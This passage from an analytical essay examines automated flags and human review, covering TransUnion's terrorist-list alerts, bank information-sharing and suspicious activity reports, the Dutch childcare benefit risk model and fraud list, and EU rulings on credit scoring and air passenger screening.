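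The wording made the imbalance worse. Someone who reads that a customer's name "matches" a terrorist list will not guess that the chance of a true match is one in 5,000, as in the example above. At that rate, the largest civil penalty averages about $215 per alert. If the salesman believes the chance is one in ten, the figure is $107,500, and refusing the customer looks like the only sane choice. A more careful phrase such as "potential match" would have helped a little, but it still doesn't show how rarely the alerts are right, and the person who clears the customer still takes the blame for a mistake.

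Officials were also asking for different things. In October 2010 the head of OFAC wrote to TransUnion that alerts without basic checks could "create more confusion than clarity" and harm innocent customers. On February 7, 2011, twenty days before Ramirez's visit, the company replied that its contracts had always forbidden clients to refuse customers based on an alert. It added that some of its clients' auditors and examiners expected more flags, and that some banks believed their regulators would reject any program that found only exact matches. TransUnion had an interest in shifting the blame, but its complaint is plausible, since examiners seldom meet the customers whom a bank flagged by mistake.

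OFAC still relies on people to catch these errors. Its answer to the question *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* calls human intervention "critical" because software may flag transactions that have nothing to do with a listed person. However, the advice does not make anyone responsible for a customer who is turned away without a check.

### Who could sue

Ramirez sued on behalf of 8,185 people who had asked TransUnion for their files between January and July 2011 and received the same kind of letter. During those seven months, the company had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses that might offer them credit. In 2017 a jury found that TransUnion had willfully broken the law and awarded each person $984.22 in statutory damages and $6,353.08 in punitive damages, more than $60 million in all. The appeals court reduced the punitive damages to four times the statutory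 damages, cutting the total to about $40 million.

In June 2021 the Supreme Court ruled, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 could seek damages in federal court over the inaccurate alerts. Federal courts hear only cases in which the plaintiff has suffered a concrete harm. The majority compared the alerts to defamation, which requires that a false statement reach somebody else. They likened a false alert that stayed in TransUnion's files to an insulting letter that the writer leaves in a desk drawer. The other 6,332 people had faced a risk of harm but had not shown that the harm occurred.

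Comparing a credit file to something kept in a desk drawer is reasonable up to a point, but the appeals court had pointed out that credit reports exist to be sent to third parties, and that TransUnion could supply one to a lender at a moment's notice. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the dissenters, argued that a person whose own legal rights have been violated should not need to prove any further injury.

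The ruling left TransUnion's duty of accuracy in place but greatly reduced what the company would have to pay for breaching it. At the appeals court's figure of about $4,921 per person, damages for 1,853 people would total roughly $9 million instead of $40 million. People who find a false alert before any lender has seen it may still ask a court to order a correction if they can show that the harm is imminent and substantial. But they cannot get damages in federal court for the risk alone, so the company pays mainly for errors that have already reached a business.

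### Asking every bank at once

Under Section 314(a) of the Patriot Act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, investigators can also directly ask financial institutions across the country whether they hold a particular person's accounts. The eCFR's *Information sharing between government agencies and financial institutions* (31 CFR 1010.520) sets out the procedure.

The investigating agency certifies in writing that each person or organization named is engaged in terrorism or money laundering, or that it reasonably suspects this on credible evidence. It must also supply enough details, such as a birth date or Social Security number, to distinguish people with similar names, a stricter requirement than TransUnion set for itself. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, reviews the request and passes it to banks. Each bank then searches its current accounts,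 accounts from the past twelve months and certain transactions from the past six months, and reports any match.

A match shows investigators where someone banks but not what they spent. To get account records, they need a subpoena or other legal process. Talking Points Memo quotes Nicholas Anthony of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, who objects that no judge approves the search. Supporters can answer that the first step reveals relatively little and spares investigators from sending subpoenas to thousands of banks. But a complete list of where a person or group keeps money is already valuable, especially to an investigator who wants to know who pays for a protest.

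The regulation allows a bank to use a 314(a) request for three purposes, one of which is deciding whether to open or keep an account or carry out a transaction. It does not require a bank to do any of this. The government therefore treats the request as advisory, but each bank may treat it as enough reason to turn the customer away. Under the manual that federal bank examiners use, however, a person's appearance in a 314(a) request should not be the only reason for reporting that person as suspicious.

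Leaving the choice to banks has a sensible rationale. A bank that learns investigators suspect a customer of laundering money may not want to handle the next transfer, and a rule forcing it to would be hard to defend. But the bank sees only a name and some identifying details, not the evidence, so it can't judge whether the suspicion is well founded. It is also not allowed to tell the customer about the request, so someone who loses an account this way has nothing to dispute.

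The rule also allows banks in a separate sharing program to exchange information about a person named in a FinCEN request, as long as they don't reveal that FinCEN asked. A bank could then receive the same suspicion from both FinCEN and another bank without knowing that both came from one request.

### The growth of bank searches and their use against protest groups

Investigators used the tool nearly 9,600 times between late 2002 and the end of September 2026, according to NPR's *How the White House is targeting the left using a post-9/11 playbook*. About 32% of those requests came in the last three fiscal years, or roughly 1,000 a year, compared with a little over 300 a year before. The number of people affected is larger, because one request can name many people. Talking Points Memo connects a case number in one set of government emails to a search for 29 subjects.

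Much of the increase is probably unrelated to protesters. The three-year period began in October 2023, well before President Trump returned to office, and money-laundering requests grew especially fast in the last two years, when the government was pursuing drug cartels. Searches also take much less work than they once did. Jamal El-Hindi, a former FinCEN official, told NPR that the bureau at first worried about overwhelming banks and that it generally intended the tool for serious and urgent cases. Computers have since removed most of that burden, and with it a practical reason to limit requests. FinCEN's figures for fiscal 2026 don't separate terrorism from money laundering, so we can't tell from them how much of the growth is political.

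In February 2026 agents of Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of Immigration and Customs Enforcement, opened "Operation Puppet Master" to investigate who funded the groups behind mass protests against immigration enforcement in Minneapolis. One agent said the investigation involved "protest domestic terrorist financing". Prosecutors later charged 15 people with conspiring to impede law enforcement, and the government had to hand over records to the defendants' lawyers.

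NPR reports that some of those records show HSI submitted a 314(a) request about the Service Employees International Union. Kevin Riach, who represents one of the defendants, says other documents point to a similar request about the Communications Workers of America. These are two of the country's largest unions, and Riach called the idea that they finance terrorism "ludicrous". The Department of Homeland Security declined to comment because the case is in court, and FinCEN did not respond when NPR asked what crime the requests had cited.

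Without the certifications, nobody outside the government can tell whether the agents had credible evidence. They may have found a suspicious payment through a union account. But the law requires them to suspect the named party itself of terrorism or money laundering, and organizing or paying for a protest is neither. If the agents applied that requirement too loosely, a bank could not have noticed, because it receives the same kind of request for a union as for a drug cartel. There is no public count of the accounts that banks have closed or refused after such requests.

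### Suspicious activity reports and closed accounts

Banks report suspicions to the government far more often than the government reports them to banks. American banks must file a suspicious activity report when they suspect that transactions of $5,000 or more involve crime, are meant to evade the reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. Monitoring software usually flags the activity first, and a bank employee then reviews it and decides whether to file. In fiscal 2023, financial institutions filed about 4.6 million of these reports.

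The law makes it safer for a bank to file a report than not to. A bank can be fined heavily for missing a money launderer, but it is legally protected from being sued for reporting an innocent customer. It is not allowed to tell the customer about the report. Reports are supposed to be only leads for investigators, and many describe unusual but lawful activity, such as a restaurant owner depositing a lot of cash.

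FinCEN and the federal banking regulators stated in January 2021 that no rule requires a bank to end its relationship with a customer after one or more suspicious activity reports. Law enforcement agencies sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so that they can trace the money. Under their manual, though, examiners expect banks to have a policy for customers who are the subject of repeated reports, including when to consider closing their accounts. Each new report takes staff time and adds legal risk, so if a customer brings in little profit, a bank may close the account without concluding that the customer did anything wrong.

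Several reports may reflect one repeated mistake, because the software can flag the restaurant owner's weekly cash deposits repeatedly. The same may be true of a series of chats that ChatGPT has ended automatically.

Banks also judge some customers by category. The Ninth Circuit's *Nia v. Bank of America, N.A.* (2026) describes a Treasury risk matrix that lists "nonresident aliens" and "foreign customers" as high-risk for the purposes of a sanctions program. The matrix is meant to help banks decide which customers to check more closely, but those categories include a great many people with no connection to sanctions. A bank that finds the extra checks too expensive can avoid them by turning such customers away.

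On August 7, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans*, against "debanking", which means refusing or closing accounts because of a customer's political or religious beliefs or lawful business. The order called for banking decisions to be based on individualized, objective and risk-based analysis. It also told regulators to look for past cases of unlawful debanking and to stop criticizing banks over "reputation risk", the danger that a customer might embarrass the bank. One of the order's examples was that the government had encouraged banks, after the January 2021 attack on the Capitol, to flag payments that included words such as "Trump" or "MAGA".

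Banking trade groups welcomed the order but mostly blamed regulators. They argued that banks have every reason to serve as many customers as they can, but that vague rules and heavy-handed supervision had prevented them from doing so. JPMorgan Chase denied that it closes accounts for political reasons. The banks are partly right, since examiners did encourage caution and secrecy rules can prevent a bank from explaining a closure. But regulators did not choose which customers to drop, and a bank that closes accounts after a fixed number of reports set that rule itself.

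The order would help a gun shop or a church that lost its account because the bank disliked it. It would help much less when a bank closes someone's account because their ordinary transactions keep triggering the software, since the bank can describe the closure as risk-based and the customer can't see the reports behind it.

It also fits poorly with NSPM-7, which Trump signed seven weeks later. The memorandum directed the Treasury to trace the funding of domestic terrorism and political violence and, as needed, to guide banks on filing suspicious activity reports about it. Reporting payments for a planned attack is reasonable, but given the political views the memorandum singles out, a bank trying to please the government could flag left-wing donations much as the order accused banks of flagging right-wing ones.

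### Living people recorded as dead

In April 2025 the Trump administration added more than 6,000 living immigrants to the Social Security Administration's death records. Most had entered the country legally under a temporary permission called parole, which the government had since revoked. Officials said the people were on the terrorist watchlist or had FBI criminal records, and the White House said the aim was to encourage immigrants to leave.

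The agency keeps these records so it can stop paying benefits to people who have died. Other agencies, banks and credit bureaus use versions of them to prevent fraud in dead people's names. Someone wrongly listed as dead may be unable to work legally, receive benefits, use a bank account or get a credit card. The normal checks that employers and banks run are enough to cause this, even if they don't know that the person is a suspected terrorist.

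This makes the entry more powerful than the alert that stopped Ramirez. His credit report contained the birth dates that proved the mistake, so a more careful salesman could have sold him the car. A bank clerk who looks up an immigrant in the death records sees a false statement of fact from a normally reliable source, with no accusation to weigh. Even if the government was right to suspect some of these people, they were alive, and the records were never meant to list people it wanted to exclude.

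Accidental errors of this kind were already a known problem. The Social Security Administration has said that less than a third of 1% of the roughly 3 million deaths reported to it each year are mistakes, which could still mean several thousand living people reported dead. They can usually correct the record by visiting a Social Security office with identification. An immigrant whose parole the government has just revoked can try the same, but may reasonably fear being arrested there.

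## The Dutch tax authority's fraud scores and fraud list

Unlike the car dealer who turned Sergio Ramirez away without making a two-minute check, staff at the Dutch tax authority reviewed by hand the benefit claims that a risk model selected from 2013 to 2019. Even so, the government later recognized thousands of the parents concerned as victims of unjust treatment. The authority also kept a list of suspected fraudsters, the Fraud Signalling Facility (FSV), where an anonymous tip could remain for years alongside cases of proven fraud.

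The Dutch state pays part of the childcare costs of about 583,000 households. It pays in advance, largely on trust, and claims back any overpayment later. Around 2013 it became known that a criminal group had brought people from Bulgaria, registered them at Dutch addresses, claimed benefits in their names and sent them home with a little cash. This "Bulgarian fraud" led the tax authority to look harder for abuse, and its fraud scores and fraud list both started that year.

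### How the model picked claims

The model learned from past claims that staff had already judged correct or incorrect. The junior minister responsible for benefits described how it worked in a letter to parliament (Staatssecretaris van Financiën, 2021). Before each monthly payment of childcare and rent benefit, the software gave every pending decision a score between 0 and 1. The average was 0.05, and more than 90% of claims scored below 0.2. The claims with the highest scores went to staff for review. The number sent depended on how many staff were free that month, not on a fixed risk threshold.

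For childcare benefit, the model's inputs included income, benefit debts, the number of children, the type of care, the distance between home and nursery, whether the parent was single, and whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Not having Dutch nationality raised the score. Applicants with both Dutch and another nationality counted as Dutch. Staff had included nationality because of the Bulgarian fraud, and because in their experience foreign applicants made more mistakes. As the model's data came to include more correct claims from non-Dutch parents, nationality affected the score less, and the tax authority dropped it for childcare benefit in October 2018.

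Dropping it earlier might not have been enough, because the model also used the age of an applicant's citizen service number, which shows roughly how long they have lived in the country. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the report that led members of parliament to demand the model's publication, calls such a stand-in a proxy.

No single feature could put someone in the top group, but the features together selected a distinct kind of family. *Overzicht van de analyse op de uitkomsten van het risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official comparison, found that 23% of the selected childcare claimants had a partner, against 86% of all claimants. Some skew is unsurprising because the poorest families get the largest benefits, but the junior minister conceded that bias could not be ruled out.

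In July 2020, the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens) found in *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* that the model's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory, because a less intrusive method would have been enough. The tax authority had told the regulator in 2017 that it did not select people for checks by nationality, but its benefits director corrected that answer two years later. The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021.

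### Why the reviewers did not protect families

The reviewers knew neither the score nor why a claim had been selected. This had some merit, because they could not defer to a score they had not seen. Automation bias, at least in its simplest form, therefore does not explain what went wrong. But without knowing why a claim stood out, the reviewers could not settle the one doubtful point and close the file. They checked each claim against the legal requirements and asked the parent for documents if something seemed wrong.

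The flag had already done some harm by the time anyone opened the file. A parent with a new claim got no money until the review was over, which could take several months. Parents who already received a benefit kept the old amount but had to wait for any increase. The flag was advisory for the final decision, but being selected for review was enough to delay payment.

The request for documents should have produced new evidence, but often it produced none, and staff counted that against the parent. They cut the benefit if the papers did not arrive or if the tax authority failed to record them properly. The E-Verify rule that lets an employer dismiss a worker who does not contest a mismatch has the same weakness.

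*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen*, an official count for 2014 to 2019, gives the results of 26,054 reviews of childcare claims.

| Result of the review | Number of claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit stopped | 10,181 | 39% |
| Benefit lowered | 6,155 | 24% |
| No change | 7,866 | 30% |
| Benefit raised | 1,813 | 7% |

On average, the yearly benefit fell by about €4,500, or 45%.

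By law, staff had to send a reminder before stopping a benefit over missing documents, but they seldom did. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), a later official study, looked at 100 childcare claims that the model had selected and staff had stopped. In 88 of them the parent had not fully answered the first letter, and staff sent a reminder in only six of those cases. Some teams used a letter that reminded the parent and stopped the benefit at the same time. In the study's full sample of 600 selected childcare claims, 67 parents objected or asked for a revision, and 46 of them succeeded. As with complaints about the watchlist, those who object probably have the better cases, but a success rate of 69% is still alarming.

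Until the end of 2019, the tax authority applied the law so strictly that an official could stop and reclaim childcare benefit because of missing information or because a parent had not paid a small part of their share of the costs. Suppose a mother received €10,000 in a year, about the average for the selected claims, and could not prove that she had paid the last €300 of her share. She could lose the benefit and owe the state thousands of euros, even if her child had been at the nursery every day. A more careful review under the same rule would have reached the same result.

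The tax authority put the label "intent or gross negligence" on people it believed had deliberately given wrong information or withheld it. At times, a debt above a certain amount triggered the label automatically. The authority applied the label after 3,085 of the 26,054 childcare reviews, and a parent who received it could lose the chance to repay in affordable installments. A parent with a high score could therefore be reviewed, owe money because of a missing receipt, and be found to have acted in bad faith because of the size of the debt, without anyone examining what the parent had intended.

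The reviewers' decisions also went back into the model as new examples, so a claim stopped over a lost letter could train it to rate similar parents as likely to file incorrect claims. The tax authority added some randomly chosen claims, which would have limited the effect, and the shrinking weight of nationality shows that the model could unlearn a pattern. Still, the 63% of reviews that ended in a cut or a stop shows only how often staff found fault under a very strict rule. It is almost no evidence of fraud, so it can't be used to measure the model's precision.

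### Half a million unproven signals

The fraud list had no comparable review step. In *Verwerkingen van persoonsgegevens in de Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV)* (2021), the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens counted 542,284 entries on at least 244,273 people. At least 1,782 of these people were children when staff added them to the list. The tax authority called the entries signals, and about 87% of them concerned taxes and 10% concerned benefits.

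Signals came from police, municipalities, anonymous tip lines and the tax authority's own selection software. One employee told investigators that when someone wrote in about a neighbor's big car, staff thought nine times out of ten that the tip was baseless, but they recorded it anyway. Some entries concerned victims of fraud, and others recorded only that another agency had asked for information about a person.

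The entry form had a box marked "fraud". The department for individual taxpayers uploaded tax returns in bulk with this box already ticked. An employee explained that the department did this because it ended up correcting about 80% of the returns it examined, and that colleagues had assumed the tick would have no consequences. But a wrong deduction is not the same as fraud, and the other 20% of returns needed no correction. In two of the three main departments, staff who investigated a signal and found no fraud did not normally record that finding, so the suspicion remained.

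The software also showed how many times a person was already on the list because, according to an internal assessment, one tip meant nothing but two could be a reason to investigate. Yet the earlier entry could be a suspicion that a colleague had already dismissed.

Each system fed the other to a limited extent. Ministers told parliament that the tax authority had initially used the fraud list to fill the risk model. The 2024 study found that 28 of 1,200 claims the model selected led to an entry on the list within a year.

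### Who saw the list and the scores

Until May 2019, more than 5,000 employees could open the fraud list. The tax authority then cut the number to about 1,300, after checking who needed access. Some counter staff could see that a person was on the list but not why. Others could export entries to a spreadsheet, and the system kept no record of who viewed or copied them. An internal privacy check found serious problems in April 2018, but the tax authority switched the list off only in February 2020, after questions from journalists.

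The tax authority also used the list when sharing information with other government bodies and with joint teams, and staff consulted it for the Financial Expertise Centre, a partnership that protects the integrity of the financial sector. It is less clear how widely the entries themselves were shared. In May 2023 the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023), by then the junior minister for taxation, reported 47 internal emails with spreadsheets that mostly showed whether people were on the list. The tax authority was still checking whether those spreadsheets had stayed within the organization, and whether information from other lists of this kind had reached municipalities.

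The benefit model's scores did not spread as far, but they were also used beyond their purpose. In December 2021 parliament heard that investigations into organized benefit fraud had not used them. Four months later the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) corrected this, reporting that a screening team had added the scores to its assessments of possible fraud and that the benefits department had used them in its own inquiries into suspected terrorist financing. The scores were meant to predict mistakes in childcare claims, so they are very poor evidence of terrorist financing.

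The accounting firm PwC then traced the scores, and the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2023) summarized its findings. The benefits department had refused outside requests for the scores, and PwC found no sign that other agencies had used them. But the department proposed 107 addresses for joint home inspections at least partly because of the scores, including 56 solely because of them. Benefits changed at 11 of the 107 addresses. An inspection required at least two agencies to select the same address, which was a safeguard as long as they had different reasons for selecting it.

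### From "possible" to "proven"

PwC also studied how the fraud list affected the 9,084 people the benefits department put on it between 2014 and 2019. It examined 450 files and scaled up the results. The two junior finance ministers at the time passed these results on to parliament (Staatssecretarissen van Financiën, 2021).

| Effect | Estimated people | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewed every new claim or change by hand | 4,300 | 48% |
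| Final benefit decision postponed, for more than a year | 4,300 | 47% |
| No debt settlement or payment plan, possibly because of the list | 1,000 | 12% |
| Benefit stopped though staff had established no breach | 500 | 6% |
| Benefit stopped on the day of the entry | 250 | 3% |
| No material effect | 1,100 | 12% |

The refused debt arrangements are the clearest case of a flag changing meaning as it passed from one group of staff to another. Benefits staff ticked a box called "1x1" for possible fraud. Debt collectors read the tick as proven fraud, concluded that the person had acted in bad faith, and turned down requests for help. This could happen without either group breaking its own rules. PwC could not show that the tick caused every refusal, and it did not judge whether any of the effects were deserved.

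Most people on the list did not know they were on it. Letters asking them for more information usually left out the tip or selection rule that had prompted the letter, and even a formal request to see their own data would not have revealed the entry. In April 2022 the regulator fined the finance minister €3.7 million over the list. The European Data Protection Board's notice, *Tax Administration fined for fraud 'black list'*, attributes the largest part of the fine, €1 million, to the lack of a legal basis, and €750,000 to incorrect and outdated information.

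### The model's share of the blame

Accounts of the childcare scandal differ on how much the software mattered. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) says the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud as a result of the system. Its FAQ on the same research, *Veelgestelde vragen over het rapport Xenofobe Machines* (2021), calls the model a small but important part of the scandal.

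The later figures fit the more modest claim better. The model selected the childcare claims of 20,022 people from 2014 to 2019, and by January 2024 the government had recognized 4,451 of them as victims, at least provisionally. That is less than a quarter of 20,000, the lowest number "tens of thousands" could mean. The count leaves out people selected in 2013 and people whom the scores affected in other ways, but it includes parents whose trouble may have had nothing to do with the selection. Other parents came under suspicion through investigations of whole groups, where officials also used nationality in a way the regulator found discriminatory.

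The 2024 study went further in clearing the model. It compared 1,200 claims that the model had selected with 1,200 that the benefits department had picked for review in other ways, and found no sign that staff had treated those the model had selected more harshly. The comparison group for rent benefit was unsuitable. For childcare benefit, 146 of 500 claimants selected by the model had been recognized as victims, against 145 of 500 in the comparison group. These figures exclude a group that the researchers had chosen because they were victims.

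This is good evidence that the harshness did not come from the score, but it cannot show that the model was harmless. The researchers picked equal numbers of stopped, lowered, unchanged and raised claims for both groups, so they could not tell whether claims the model selected were more likely to be stopped. Both groups also consisted of people already marked as high-risk. One difference did count against the model. After a review, staff ordered manual checks of all future changes for 39% of the childcare claimants the model had selected, compared with 31% of the others.

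The model helped decide which families faced a review, while law and policy set the consequences. Under milder rules, a wrongly selected family would have faced a delay and some paperwork. Even without the model, the same rules would have ruined families whom staff found by other means. The discrimination was also wrong in itself, even for a foreign parent whose benefit stayed the same after months of waiting.

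The 2024 parliamentary inquiry found that the model had no statistically relevant indicators and no correction for bias, and that its use led to unequal treatment and stigma. The report, published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, also concludes that members of parliament had themselves driven the harsh fraud policy, and that plans justifying enforcement by the money it would bring in had reinforced that policy.

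### Compensation and new safeguards

The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. Parents whom the recovery agency recognizes as victims receive at least €30,000, including those whose problems began with the model. The government has been much slower to settle compensation for the flags themselves. In 2023 ministers were still deciding what to offer people harmed by the fraud list, and in December 2024 they had not decided whether the model's use alone entitled anyone to compensation.

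Some repairs address the causes. Since 2019 the tax authority has been allowed to use nationality in its checks only where a law expressly provides for it and the check requires it. The benefits department has abolished the letter that served as a reminder and stopped the benefit at the same time, and has deleted manual-check orders that were more than a year old. It says it will now use the old model only for research. At the end of 2024 it was testing a new model for rent benefit, and privacy and human rights assessments were due to finish before regular use. The department is doing this because it can't review millions of claims by hand and needs some way to choose which to check.

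In February 2020 a Dutch court ruled that SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, violated human rights. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) examines the ruling. The government opened a public register of its algorithms in December 2022. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that public bodies use to judge eligibility for essential benefits as high-risk, and requires those bodies to assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it. Separate European court rulings address when a score itself counts as an automated decision. These measures came too late to protect the students in Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* (2024), which describes discriminatory fraud detection at DUO, the agency that pays student grants.

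People still have difficulty finding out why an official suspected them of fraud. In 2022 and 2023 the Council of State, the highest court for most disputes with the government, held that the reason for starting a fraud investigation is not in itself personal data. A person under investigation can ask to see the facts on file about them, but has no right under privacy law to the documents explaining why the investigation began. To challenge that reasoning, they have to wait for a decision against them and contest it in court.

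## European court rulings on credit scores and air passenger screening

In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that a credit score can itself be a decision and not just advice to the bank. A loan applicant turned down over a poor score has a better chance of finding out why than someone under investigation for fraud in the Netherlands. In 2022 the court allowed governments to keep screening air passengers with software whose matches are mostly wrong, as long as a person reviews each match before it goes to the police. In both cases the court had to decide how much protection a person later in the process provides.

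### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats the article as a ban, so an organization can break it even if nobody complains.

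The ban does not apply when automating the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorizes it, or when the person explicitly agrees. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the result. A law that authorizes automated decisions must include suitable safeguards.

The word "solely" is the weak point, as it was in TransUnion's contracts with car dealers. If an employee has to click a button before a refusal goes out, an organization can say that the decision was not solely automated. The problem gets worse when one company calculates a score and another uses it to make the decision, because the first can say it decides nothing and the second may not know how the score was calculated.

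### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA is a German company that sells credit scores to banks and other businesses. After it sent a bank negative information about a woman identified in court papers as OQ, the bank refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it refused to list the factors or their weights, which it considered trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual decisions.

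The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU examined each condition of Article 22 in turn.

The GDPR does not define "decision", but its preamble says the word may include "a measure", and the court found it broad enough to cover calculating a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's software did this automatically. It was harder to establish that the score had a significant effect, because a score affects no one until someone uses it. For this, the court relied on a finding by the referring court in Wiesbaden that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. It concluded that a score is an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it.

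The court therefore looked for automation at SCHUFA and for the effect at the bank. A loan officer's signature on the refusal changes neither, unless officers depart from the score often enough that banks are no longer "drawing strongly" on it. The ruling makes Article 22 much harder to avoid than its wording alone would suggest.

The court also said that accepting SCHUFA's description of its role would leave a gap in legal protection and create a risk that companies would circumvent Article 22. People who face an automated decision have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the score were only a preparatory step, OQ could not claim that information from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision. She might be able to claim it from the bank, but the bank generally would not have it, so she would never learn why she could not borrow.

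Under the ruling, SCHUFA could still produce credit scores if one of the three exceptions applied. The Wiesbaden court thought that only one section of the German data protection act could provide an exception, but it had serious doubts about that section, partly because it regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU sent the question back to Wiesbaden.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal commentary, points out that the outcome depends on a factual finding about how banks behave. This is the ruling's main strength, because a label or a contract clause cannot change what banks do with a score. Oddly, though, the same score could count as a decision if the bank receiving it follows it, but only as information if the bank doesn't, so SCHUFA's legal duties depend on the habits of clients it may know little about.

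The court also did not say how often a lender must follow a score to draw strongly on it. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 applicants with low scores clearly does, but at 60 in 100 the answer is uncertain. A high rate is also ambiguous. The bank's staff may be copying the score, or they may be checking each applicant's income and debts and reaching the same conclusion on their own, which would happen often if the score were any good. Someone would have to look at what the staff read before refusing to tell which it was.

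### SCHUFA after the ruling

On the day of the judgment, SCHUFA said that most of its clients considered its scores important but not usually decisive on their own. If that is true, many of its scores fall outside the ruling. But any scoring company would now want its clients to say this, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the Wiesbaden court's finding that low scores nearly always led to refusals.

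To settle the matter, the German government approved a draft law in February 2024 that would have given scoring a new legal basis and barred it from using some kinds of data, including home addresses. The bill lapsed when parliament broke up early for the 2025 election. SCHUFA meanwhile announced a simpler score based on twelve criteria, which consumers could calculate themselves. This addresses OQ's complaint about secrecy fairly directly. It would not stop a bank from rejecting everyone below a cutoff, but applicants who can see how their score is calculated have a much better chance of spotting a wrong entry.

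### A refusal over ten euros a month

The next case concerned how much a company has to explain. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit assessment company, had found her credit standing insufficient. But her score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), so she could not work out from the score alone why she had been refused.

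An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet owed a customer meaningful information about the logic of her credit assessment. The court enforcing that judgment asked the CJEU what the company had to hand over. According to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU ruled in February 2025 that the company must describe the procedure it actually applied so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how.

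Sending her the algorithm would not be enough, because few people could make sense of it. The court suggested telling a customer to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. This would be less complete than a list of weights but much more useful to her. If she learns that she would have passed with a longer history at her current address, she can check whether the company has the right date for her move.

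Trade secrets no longer justify a flat refusal like the one OQ received. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's. National law may not impose a general rule excluding trade secrets from the right of access. This is a sensible compromise, but it will be slow, and few people will go to court over a phone contract. The customer in this case needed one final judgment to establish that she was owed an explanation and further proceedings to find out what it should contain.

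### Matching air passengers

The GDPR leaves most police work to separate legislation, so Article 22 does not govern the software that screens air passengers. The Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive has a similar rule, which bars authorities from relying solely on automated processing for decisions that harm or significantly affect a passenger.

A passenger name record is an airline's booking file, which can include the itinerary, contact details, payment method, baggage and the names of people on the same booking. *The Never-Ending Story of PNR Profiling and Surveillance of Movement* stresses that airlines first collected these data for business and that governments then repurposed them to pick out "risky" travelers. This is scope creep, even though a law authorizes it. The European Commission (2020) argues in its review of the directive that governments ask only for data airlines already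 hold, which is less intrusive than making passengers fill in a new form.

Airlines send the files to a passenger information unit in each country 24 to 48 hours before departure. Software there checks them against police databases of wanted people and objects. It also looks for preset patterns, such as a route that is longer and more expensive than a tourist would choose, luggage that doesn't suit the length of the trip, or a ticket from an agency that traffickers are known to use. An employee must review any hit by "non-automated means" and either discard it or pass it to the police, customs or another authority.

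A database hit means a passenger may be someone an authority is already looking for, and a reviewer can often confirm or rule that out by checking the birth date. A pattern hit flags someone nobody suspected before, so the reviewer has no file to compare it with and must judge whether an unusual journey is grounds for suspicion.

The Commission lists successes for both database checks and pattern checks. A database check helped police arrest a kidnapping suspect on arrival, and his car's navigation system led them to the victim's body. A pattern check flagged a traveler who was hiding his destination and later proved to belong to a violent extremist group. These cases show that the system can help solve very serious crimes. However, national authorities chose the cases, and the Commission does not say how many passengers matched the same patterns for innocent reasons.

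### How many flags reviewers pass on

The table compares the Commission's EU figures with later ones for Germany. The 2024 German data come from heise online's *BKA*, and the 2025 data from the Deutscher Bundestag's *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (2026), a government answer to opposition questions in parliament. The German percentages are approximate because the government counts cases, and one passenger can cause several.

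| | Flagged by software | Passed on after review | Share of flags passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2018 | 0.25% of passengers | 0.04% | 16% |
| EU, 2019 | 0.59% of passengers | 0.11% | 19% |
| Germany, 2024 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 42% |
| Germany, 2025 | 0.14% | 0.06% | 41% |

Out of a million passengers in 2019, the software flagged 5,900, and reviewers passed on 1,100. The Commission presents this as proof that the system is well targeted, since more than 99% of travelers never come to an official's attention. The CJEU looked at the same document and saw something less flattering. In 2018 and 2019, it observed, at least five out of six people whom the software identified turned out on review to be wrong matches. (The Commission's percentages give 84% for 2018 and 81% for 2019, so "about five in six" would have been more accurate.)

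These rates measure what reviewers did and are weak evidence of who was dangerous. If a careless reviewer forwarded every hit, the software would look perfect. Reviewers surely forwarded hits on some harmless people, and they may have discarded some correct matches because the offense was too minor for the directive.

In 2025 Germany's software produced 242,427 cases from databases and 4,615 from patterns. Reviewers looked at all of them and forwarded 100,406. About 76,000 of these concerned wanted objects, presumably passports reported lost or stolen in many cases. The government has no data on what came of them. The large number of object matches probably helps explain why Germany forwards a larger share of cases than the EU did in 2019, since a document number is easier to confirm than a name.

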